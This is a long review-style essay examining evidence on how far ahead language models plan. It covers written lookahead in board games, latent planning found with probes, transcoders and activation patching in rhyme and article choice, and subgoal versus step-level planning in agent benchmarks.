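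Chen and colleagues ran two checks on this result. First, they simulated players who followed one rule or the other and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify which. It could for 12 of the 13 models. Second, they replaced the hand-picked patterns with 14 general counts of each side's pieces in every line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted best, but γ was no longer zero for three models: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at the medium setting. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 is enough to make Q clearly better than P, although Chen and colleagues describe these values as little weight.

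The full-tree rule may also be at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose the model in the example mentions a third move, R, which scores 4 right after it is played, but writes no opponent reply to it. The full-tree rule leaves R at 4 and ranks it above both P and Q, although R may have an equally bad reply. Since models wrote no reply to most of their first moves, the rule must often compare one move's score before the opponent's reply with another's score after it. If models write most about the moves they end up playing, this mismatch would make the rule predict badly even for a model that used its deeper analysis sensibly. The simulations do not resolve this, because they only compare the two rules with each other.

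All three rules that use the tree predicted moves better than the no-tree rule, so the written reasoning contains information about the choice. But part of this advantage is automatic, because the researchers left out turns on which the model played a move missing from its tree. These rules therefore chose from a short list that always included the correct move.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

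These comparisons show which rule fits the moves, but not whether the written reasoning causes the model to choose them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again from the edited text, without further thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 had first labeled each paragraph with the first move it discussed and the depth of every future move it mentioned. The labels proved reliable in a manual check of 150 paragraphs.

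The paragraphs that announced the final choice were always deleted too, because the model could otherwise have copied its answer from them. The table shows how often Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking then changed its move. A "branch" is all the text about one first move.

| Text deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0% | 1.2% |
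| The same, but with the shallow paragraphs put back | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed 2.1% of moves, so the text about the chosen move matters. The shallow paragraphs restore nearly all of that text's effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect on the choice.

That conclusion depends on what the shallow paragraphs contain. A paragraph counts as shallow if the only future moves it mentions are the model's own first moves. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs:

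1. It proposes playing in row 1, column 4.
2. It works out that the opponent must block, and that it can then create two threats at once.
3. It concludes that row 1, column 4 looks strong.

The first and third paragraphs are shallow, and the second is deep. The experiment would restore the conclusion without the analysis behind it, so the model could choose the same move by relying on that conclusion. The labeling instructions include a category for such conclusions, but the editing procedure does not exclude them from the restored text. The experiment shows that a model does not need to reread its deeper analysis, but it does not rule out that the analysis shaped the conclusion.

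The test of deeper text is also narrow. A revised version of the study, which covers three models, specifies that the last step restores only paragraphs in which every future move is a reply by the opponent. Paragraphs that contain both a first move and the reply to it stay deleted, as do any that go three plies deep. The shallow text had also already brought the rate down to 4.1%, so restoring deeper text could lower it only slightly further.

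A stronger test would delete every verdict and change the outcome of a deep line, for instance by turning a winning reply into a losing one. If the model still chose the same move, that would be strong evidence that the deep line didn't affect the choice.

Even when the researchers removed the whole branch, the model kept its original move 68% of the time. It may have relied on the opening paragraphs, which they left in place and which describe the board and its threats. It may also have favored the move in its internal activations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* likewise finds a short horizon in internal activations.

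### How far ahead do people look?

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' 1.78 plies with a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred the human figure from players' moves because they could not observe the players' thoughts.

The researchers estimated each person's planning depth with a program that imitates human play. It scores the position after each legal move, drops the moves that score much worse than the best one, and then repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. After each extension it passes the new values back by minimax. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers adjusted the program's settings until it matched a person's moves as closely as possible, and took the length of its best line as that person's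 planning depth.

The program predicted 40.8% of moves in games between 40 people, far more than chance. In an eye-tracking experiment, the squares it visited in its search resembled the squares that players looked at (an average correlation of 0.535). These results are decent evidence that people search ahead in this game.

The exact depth is much less certain. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that 4 to 6 is higher than players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest. Their program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower depths. They also caution that people plan the later moves in a line only loosely. When players had between 5 and 20 seconds per move, the estimated depth stayed around five, which seems high for a beginner with five seconds to think.

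The human figure is the length of a line of moves in a program fitted to people's moves, while the figure for language models is the number of moves they mention in their text. To compare people and models fairly, researchers could fit the same program to the models' moves, or ask people to think aloud and count the moves they mention.

Chen and colleagues also write that deeper search drives human expertise, but van Opheusden and colleagues' own results are more mixed. Over five sessions, 30 players gained an average of 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. When players had more time per move, their estimated planning depth increased, but they did not play better.

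People new to a game may look no further ahead than the models do. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. A simulated player that looks one step ahead generally captured how beginners chose their moves. It also explained 81% of the variation in people's judgments of which side a game favored, compared with 65% for one that looks about five steps ahead. Beginners are arguably the better comparison for the models, since Chen and colleagues picked four-in-a-row partly because models would have seen little of it.

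### Evidence from other games

Models write deeper lines in some other games. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from models' reasoning about life-and-death problems in Go, where a player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The average maximum depth ranged from 2.5 to 5.4, depending on the model and the type of problem. This measure appears to count the verdict at the end of a line as a level, so the number of moves is probably one lower.

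The models did not look further ahead on harder problems. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had to find the move without a list of options, its average depth was 4.8 on easy problems and 4.9 on hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 4.4%. The reference solutions average 2.8 moves in the easiest tier and at least 5.7 in every other tier.

The Go results also suggest that breadth is not valuable in itself. A basic tree search with no knowledge of Go considered about 47 moves at its widest point and solved 5% of the easy problems. The Go program KataGo, which uses a trained network to guide its search, solved 49% with the same search budget. Bai and colleagues conclude that the size and shape of a tree matter less than whether the effort goes into the right move. Effort on the right move is partly bound to go with success, because a model that gives the right answer will usually have written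 about that move.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, taught small chess models to write out several possible continuations before moving. Among the larger models, those taught this way were more likely than those trained on moves alone to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, especially when the puzzle was hard. This fits the idea that written continuations help by bringing more good moves into consideration.

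Looking further ahead may still help in some games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had a judge rate the planning depth of models' visible reasoning from 0 to 3. It also scored each game on a "temporal" scale, which it pairs with planning depth. An extra point for planning depth was worth 0.93 chips more in the third of games that scored highest on this scale than in the others. This correlation does not show that deeper reasoning caused the better results, but it is a reason not to generalize from four-in-a-row to other games.

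A model can also choose a good move when its written lookahead is wrong. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained on tic-tac-toe that wrote a plan to "force a win" in which its opponent would reply on an occupied square. The paper counts the move as optimal and takes the mismatch as a sign that the model was reacting to features of the prompt instead of searching. However, the board had only two empty squares, and both led to the same result whichever side was to move, so any legal move would have been optimal. In a second example, the board had six empty squares, and the model again described the board wrongly but found an optimal move.

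The clearest case of a model following a deep plan comes from Chinese chess. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max had to find a forced checkmate in five plies. Before its first move, it wrote out the whole sequence, including a rook sacrifice that draws an enemy horse onto the square where Red's cannon needs a piece to jump over. The game then followed that sequence exactly. A player who looked only one move ahead and counted pieces would have rejected the sacrifice.

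The paper presents this single game as an illustration, not as typical behavior. Both of Black's replies were forced, so the model had only one line to follow. DeepSeek V4 Pro found the same first move in the same position, but on its next turn it chose a different rook move, which it wrongly treated as check. Its correct first move therefore does not show that it had calculated the whole line.

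## How much do models plan before they write anything?

In four-in-a-row, a model often kept its move even without its written reasoning, so part of its planning may be latent. Researchers often look for latent planning with a probe, a small program trained to extract one kind of information from a model's activations. If a probe can identify a word several tokens before the model writes it, that suggests the model planned the word but doesn't prove it.

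### Why reading a future word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a probe can predict a model's later tokens even when the model hasn't planned them. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, because each number follows from the one before, but a probe could predict its output many tokens in advance. Probes also pick up information that a model holds but never uses.

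They therefore set two conditions. A model plans latently only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does both of the following:

- It causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token coming first. They call this forward planning.
- It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word. They call this backward planning.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. The second condition is closer to planning in the ordinary sense, since it requires a later goal to affect an earlier choice.

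### Choosing between "a" and "an"

After the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". The correct article depends on a noun the model has not written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave prompts like this to five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

A model that does not look ahead can usually be right by writing "a", the more common article. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

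The smaller models failed even when they could work out what was coming. In a similar task, some dogs leave and the model has to say how many remain. Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into features. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, and most are off at any moment. In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that favor "an". The researchers then changed these planning features in two ways:

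- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but almost only when that article was "an".
- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, and there was almost no effect where "a" was correct. Boosting random features did not help.

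This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default and only "an" requires the model to take the noun into account. Boosting also worked in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

One alternative explanation is that the "accountant" features favor "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that it passes through separate features for the article. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number are unlikely to form one unit.

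This is good evidence that the largest of the five models chooses one word based on the next. However, looking one word ahead is the shortest plan their definition allows, and a comparable test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming can require planning further ahead, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

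The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the last word and removed the comparison leading up to it, which is evidence for both forward and backward planning. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For the carrot couplet, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

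Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems, or the model does not always plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which presents a method for translating activations into ordinary text, suggests that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also plans "rabbit" in advance. Like a probe, such a readout does not show on its own that the model uses the decoded information.

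Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models plan rhymes, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, it attended to the end of the first line, retrieved the sound it had to match, and produced a word that fit.

One test for forward planning was to suppress the rhyme features at the end of the first line and add those of a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given how often they normally rhyme.

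To test for backward planning, they took second lines that a model had written with and without this intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model supply a new one while they steered it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after that line. But it did so about equally often after either line.

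In a few exceptions, features seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes adjusted the words before the phrase to fit it. They still conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare, even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

### How general is rhyme planning?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used steering, which needs no transcoder. To steer from a rhyme with "sick" to a rhyme with "pain", they subtracted the average activations at the end of "sick" lines from the average at the end of "pain" lines. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one token of a new poem.

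Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After "Soaring above", for example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "where true joy will sing". Steering it toward words like "light" changed this to "bathed in a golden light".

Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word. This meant only the rest of the second line could indicate the right rhyme. All 23 models supplied that rhyme more often than chance. In a separate task, steering a model toward a different answer to a question also shifted its choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

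Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a model picks the right article, while Maar and colleagues test whether steering changes how often it picks each one. A model that nearly always gets "an" wrong could still show a small shift under steering. The steering vector also contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, so it may push toward "a" or "an" directly rather than through the planned noun.

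The rhyme results have a similar weakness. Lines that end in "night" tend to share subjects, and a second line about the moon may lead to "light" without any plan. A bigger problem is that steering worked, in every model, at the last word of the first line, which is the word the second line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's activations is much like giving the model a different first line. A model that never planned, and only attended to that word when it reached the rhyme, would respond in the same way.

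The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use activation patching to examine this difference. They run a model on two opening lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They then copy the activations at one position from the second run into the first, and check whether the line the model writes next rhymes with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that took the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations from all layers at once.

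| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could still read rhyme information at the line break in the largest model of each family. Most of these models hold the information there but appear to get it from the rhyme word when they use it. In Gemma 3 27B, a small group of attention heads moves the information to the line break about halfway through the network, and the model uses it from there. Copying the output of five of these heads had about 90% of the effect of copying everything at the best single layer.

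The results for Gemma 3 27B come from only five pairs of prompts, and the effect in that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so they tested forward planning but not whether the planned rhyme shaped the rest of the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the line-break test on seven combinations of open model and transcoder and found no effect on the rhyme in any of them.

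The evidence for planning a whole line around its last word is therefore strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Almost all the other models in these studies are small or mid-sized open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### Planning in computer code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a later word affects earlier ones, but in program code as well as verse. Its criteria resemble Hanna and Ameisen's. A feature must point to a later token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

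Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the criteria for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. This conflicts with the claim that planning is universal, but the result comes from a single couplet, while Maar and colleagues averaged over thousands.

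The team then examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and did not classify it as either on the other 36. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model had written the instruction to sort by that element. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and left the instruction out.

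Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to write a program to compute tetrahedral numbers, using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Going by the format of their prompts, the text up to that word said only to write a function to find something. A language model cannot use text it has not yet reached, so the feature could not have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing it still changed the program, so a more general disturbance can meet the criteria for a plan.

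Without instruction tuning (further training on following requests), the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features restored the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues think this suggests that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses among plans it can already form.

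### Measuring the internal horizon

The experiments so far test whether one particular later word affects the words before it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) uses a more general measure, an estimate of how much a model's activations before it answers have in common with its activations at each later token.

Raw activations contain too many numbers for this, so an auxiliary network first compresses each set into one of a limited number of codes. Let *A* be the code for everything the model computed while reading the prompt, and *B* the code for its final layer as it produces a later token. The mutual information between them is

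*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum covers all pairs of codes. Suppose each code is 0 or 1 equally often. If *B* always equals *A*, then knowing one settles the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two are unrelated, it is 0. The researchers divide every value by the largest one in the same experiment, so the result shows how quickly the connection fades and not how much planning there is in absolute terms.

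Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on different tasks. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the ratio fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth later token, which suggests a short horizon. In a second task, the model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to give a path from a start to a goal. The ratio stayed high along the path. When the path had two intermediate points, the activations contained more information about the second than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backward from the goal, though they note that the second point may also be easier to determine from the list.

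Each of these path problems had two correct paths and a decoy. For the problems a model solved, the researchers compared how much information its activations held about the correct path it had not taken and about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for longer ones, where 1 would mean no difference. The models therefore retained some information about the other correct path, but much less clearly on the harder problems with longer paths.

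Finding information about an alternative in a model does not show that the model weighed it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes information about a possible future, the computation that works it out, and its effect on the choice. A probe that can identify the chosen option may also identify a rejected one by elimination. To rule this out, Sion built pairs of small artificial worlds in which the model made the same choice but a different one of the rejected options led onward. A probe identified that option 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Sion cautions that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

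### Tele-Lens

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* uses a probe called Tele-Lens to study models while they write out their reasoning. The probe is a small network trained to predict one of three things from one layer's activations at each token: the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer. The study covers 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on those tasks.

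In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With one digit still to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, that probability rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3 32B. The last digit was already visible in the prompt, so the models could have found the answer earlier by looking one step ahead.

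The probe could also predict upcoming tokens only a short way ahead. In the trained model, its top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, except in tasks with very repetitive reasoning. The length of the reasoning was mostly unpredictable at the start, except in Parity, where it was predictable only because longer sequences take longer to count.

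On questions of knowledge and common sense, the probe could often read a likely answer within the first few tokens. That answer was less accurate than the one the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so it looks more like an initial guess than the result of a plan. The researchers could still use it to skip the reasoning when the early signal was confident. For Qwen3 32B, this rule skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points. It never skipped the reasoning for Parity.

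The study concludes that models have a myopic horizon, but its clearest evidence, from parity, shows only that the model does not compute the answer early. Parity involves no choice between actions with different consequences. The model has to count every digit, and it can plan to do so without knowing the result, just as a person can decide to add up a column of figures without knowing the total. Predicting exact tokens may also miss a plan, because a model can express the same next step in many ways.

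This may explain why the two studies find different horizons. The path-finding models had to give a path immediately, so any work on the later points had to start inside the network. A model that writes out its reasoning can leave that work until it reaches those points.

### From words to actions

A few studies have probed for future actions directly. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Blocksworld plans of up to six steps and examined problems the models had solved. Probes could predict some of the blocks the models would choose, but less accurately for more distant steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe predicted the next action 66% of the time and the next five actions 7% of the time. Random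 guessing among four actions would get all five right 0.1% of the time, though an agent that often repeats an action would be easier to predict.

In coding tasks, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that the next subgoal can be read from the model's representations at the indentation, several tokens before the model writes the code for it. But all of these results come from reading a model's representations without changing them. The equivalent of the "rabbit" experiment would replace the representation of a later action and test whether the model's first action changes to suit the new one.

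Claude's couplet shows that a model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Claude wrote "like a starving" partly because of a word it had yet to write.

The "accountant" and rhyming examples are much weaker evidence that a model can plan actions than that it can plan words. The prompt about financial records points almost directly to "accountant", and the sound of "grab it" narrows the choice of rhyme, so neither task requires the model to work out a chain of changing states. In the three-block problem, the model has to follow how each move changes what it can do next, and its fixed number of layers limits how much of this it can do before it writes anything. Because an action takes several tokens, a model that looks eight tokens ahead may look only one or two actions ahead, far fewer than the six that the goal-counting planner needed.

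## Do models plan in small steps rather than in subgoals?

The evidence so far concerns how far ahead models look. The thesis also holds that they plan in low-level steps.

Suppose an agent in the household simulation ALFWorld has to put a hot apple on the countertop, and the apple is in the fridge. The table gives one plan at both levels, using the ALFWorld commands listed in *Act More, Decide Less* (2026).

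| Subgoal | Low-level steps |
|---|---|
| The agent has the apple | go to fridge 1; open fridge 1; take apple 1 from fridge 1 |
| The apple is hot | go to microwave 1; heat apple 1 with microwave 1 |
| The apple is on the countertop | go to countertop 1; move apple 1 to countertop 1 |

An agent that sets the three subgoals first can work out the details later. If it finds the fridge empty, it can keep the first subgoal and look for an apple elsewhere. But an agent that picks one plausible command after another could write the same seven steps, so the finished list does not show whether the agent used subgoals.

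What counts as low-level also depends on the available actions. Taking the apple is one step in ALFWorld, but a robot arm needs many small movements to do it.

### Two abilities behind the scores

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether planning is one ability or several. It uses ACPBench Hard, a benchmark of eight tasks about actions, states and plans, with 130 questions per task. The accuracy figures below are for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B with written reasoning, on the six tasks for which the paper gives them.

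| Subject | Task | What the model has to work out | Ability it mainly tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Applicability | Every action that is possible now | Operational | 39.2% |
| Actions | Action reachability | Whether an action can ever become possible | Structural | 6.9% |
| Actions | Next action | An action that leads toward the goal | Operational, weakly | – |
| States | Progression | What an action changes | Operational | 76.2% |
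| States | Reachability | Which facts can ever become true | Structural | 56.9% |
| States | Landmarks | A fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan | Structural | 53.8% |
| Plans | Validation | The first step in a plan that fails | Operational | 93.1% |
| Plans | Justification | Which steps a plan can do without | Neither clearly | – |

The researchers inferred the abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer is

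*p* = σ(θ − *b*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two abilities and multiplies their probabilities:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

Strength in one ability then cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance of success on the first ability and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly only 9% of the time.

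The researchers examined which tasks depended on each ability, then named the abilities. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is possible and what it changes. Structural enumeration covers what can or must happen across all the states a problem allows.

The study covers 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models had much more operational ability (a regression coefficient of 4.34 on the logarithm of size) but hardly any more structural ability (0.07). Written reasoning raised operational ability by 1.81 and lowered structural ability by 0.39. The study includes none of the strongest proprietary models, so the plateau in structural ability may not apply to them.

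The case for exactly two abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. The two-ability formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. Huang and colleagues also cite two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters. One favors two abilities. The other, the Bayesian information criterion, depends on the sample size, and the published values fit its formula only for a sample of nine. The study had about 30 combinations of model and condition, and with ten or more observations this criterion would favor a single ability.

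Even if there are two abilities, they do not correspond to low-level steps and subgoals. The landmark task is the closest to finding subgoals. In the three-block problem, "A is clear" is a landmark because every valid plan must take C off A. The reachability tasks cover what is possible anywhere, which a planner seldom needs to know to choose a subgoal. Qwen3.5 27B also found landmarks more often than it listed all the possible actions, although requiring a complete list is strict.

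### The same models at both levels

A more direct test is to have the same models plan the same tasks both as individual actions and as subgoals. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) did this with 18 models in two household simulations, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. For cleaning a fridge, the subgoals might be that the cloth is wet, the agent is holding it, the agent is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. A search program then found the actions that connect the subgoals. The table shows the success rates for three of the models.

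| Model | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.2% | 89.4% | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1% | 89.1% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 87.6% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

In VirtualHome, all 18 models did better with subgoals than with action sequences. In BEHAVIOR, where tasks average 14.6 steps compared with 8.8 in VirtualHome, 13 of the 18 did worse with subgoals. These models are old, but later results show the same split. The agent in *ReCAPA* (2026) scored 77% on action sequences and 53% on subgoals in BEHAVIOR. In VirtualHome, one 7-billion-parameter model in *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) scored 14% on action sequences and 41% on subgoals, and another scored 32% and 58%.

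The scoring method both helps and hurts subgoal plans in this comparison. It helps because the search program supplies the actions and each plan is scored on the best resulting sequence. But the program can insert only a limited number of actions per subgoal, so a sound plan with widely spaced subgoals may fail. Missing steps were the most common error in BEHAVIOR's subgoal plans.

*LLM-BABYBENCH* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) also tested both levels of planning, in a grid world with rooms, doors, keys and obstacles. In the Plan task, a model writes the turns and forward moves that bring the agent next to an object. In the Decompose task, it divides a whole mission into subgoals of four kinds (go next to something, open, pick up, drop), and a program carries them out.

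Models struggled as both tasks grew harder. The best models planned nearly 80% of routes correctly on small grids, but none exceeded about 20% on the largest. The researchers ranked the difficulty of missions by how many subgoals their program had to add to a direct translation of the instruction. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B ever succeeded without help on missions with seven to nine added subgoals, and no model did on missions with ten or more.

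On this benchmark, the models could not reliably divide a long mission into subgoals. However, the hardest missions also require planning furthest ahead, so a short horizon could explain the same failures. The benchmark also cannot show which level of planning is harder for models, because a Plan problem covers a single subgoal and a Decompose problem covers a whole mission.

### Plans and their execution

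Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, scored planning, execution and replanning separately for 104 tasks on live websites. One task is to find the nearest GameStop, look up its opening hours and set it as the home store. The agent lists subgoals, then tries to achieve each one by clicking, typing or opening pages. A language model judges whether the agent has succeeded, and if the agent keeps failing, it can revise the plan once.

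The main model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, averaged 5.51 subgoals per plan, compared with 3.04 in the human reference plans. It split 29.5% of the human steps into smaller ones and left out only 4.2%. For example, it split "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" into one step to find and open the activity and another to click the button that saves it.

This is the best evidence here that a model's own plans are too fine-grained, but the experiment may have caused much of the difference. The prompt told the model to consider whether each subgoal could be broken into clicks and typing, and the researchers removed overly specific steps from the human plans. When they asked for plans in PDDL instead of ordinary language, the average fell to 4.39 subgoals, so the level of detail depends partly on the requested format.

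Finer steps were also often useful. When the agent couldn't carry out a human subgoal and the model split it, the smaller steps worked in 68% of cases. But splitting subgoals that were already compact sometimes made them harder to carry out.

Execution was the larger problem. Even with the human plans, the agent completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the addresses it tried to open directly didn't work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, succeeding at 29.2% and 17.3% of tasks. All three are small, cheap models that worked from a text version of each page, so stronger models given screenshots may execute plans better.

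Revising the plan after a failure improved subgoal completion and task success, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely. This suggests that some of the original subgoals failed because the model had not yet seen how the website worked.

*SheetMind* (2025) found that GPT-5 mini did better on spreadsheet tasks with high-level commands than with only primitive operations, which suggests that models are not at their best with low-level steps. The model passed 55.2% of 221 tasks with high-level commands but only 18 tasks with primitive operations, and all 18 would have passed with no changes to the spreadsheet.

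Robotics researchers often assume that language models are better at high-level planning than at low-level control, and divide the work accordingly. *Plan-Seq-Learn* (Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues) uses a language model to write a plan such as "grasp the silver nut, place it on the silver peg", followed by the same steps for the gold nut. A motion planner brings the arm to each object, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning handles the contact. The system succeeded more than 85% of the time on tasks with up to ten stages.

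That success shows that a model can supply useful subgoals for such tasks, but since the designers gave it no other role, it does not show that the model would choose to work in subgoals on its own. The plans are also fairly easy, because the instruction to put each nut on its peg nearly lists the subgoals.

### Prompting for subgoals

If prompting a model for subgoals improves its results, it may not have been making full use of them before. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on five sets of long tasks, including Blocksworld and changing a car tire. The standard agent chose one action at a time and kept every past action and observation in its prompt. HiAgent works differently:

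1. The model writes a subgoal before it acts.
2. It chooses actions for that subgoal and keeps their full record in the prompt.
3. When it judges the subgoal complete, it replaces the record with a short summary and writes the next subgoal.
4. If it later needs the details of an earlier subgoal, it can retrieve them.

The average success rate rose from 21% to 42%, and the average number of steps fell from 26.4 to 22.6. However, HiAgent both has the model write subgoals and shortens its prompt. Hu and colleagues separated these effects on the tire task, where the standard agent succeeded 10% of the time, an agent that wrote subgoals but kept the full record 40%, and HiAgent 60%. Every success rate on this task is a multiple of 10%, so the task may include only ten problems.

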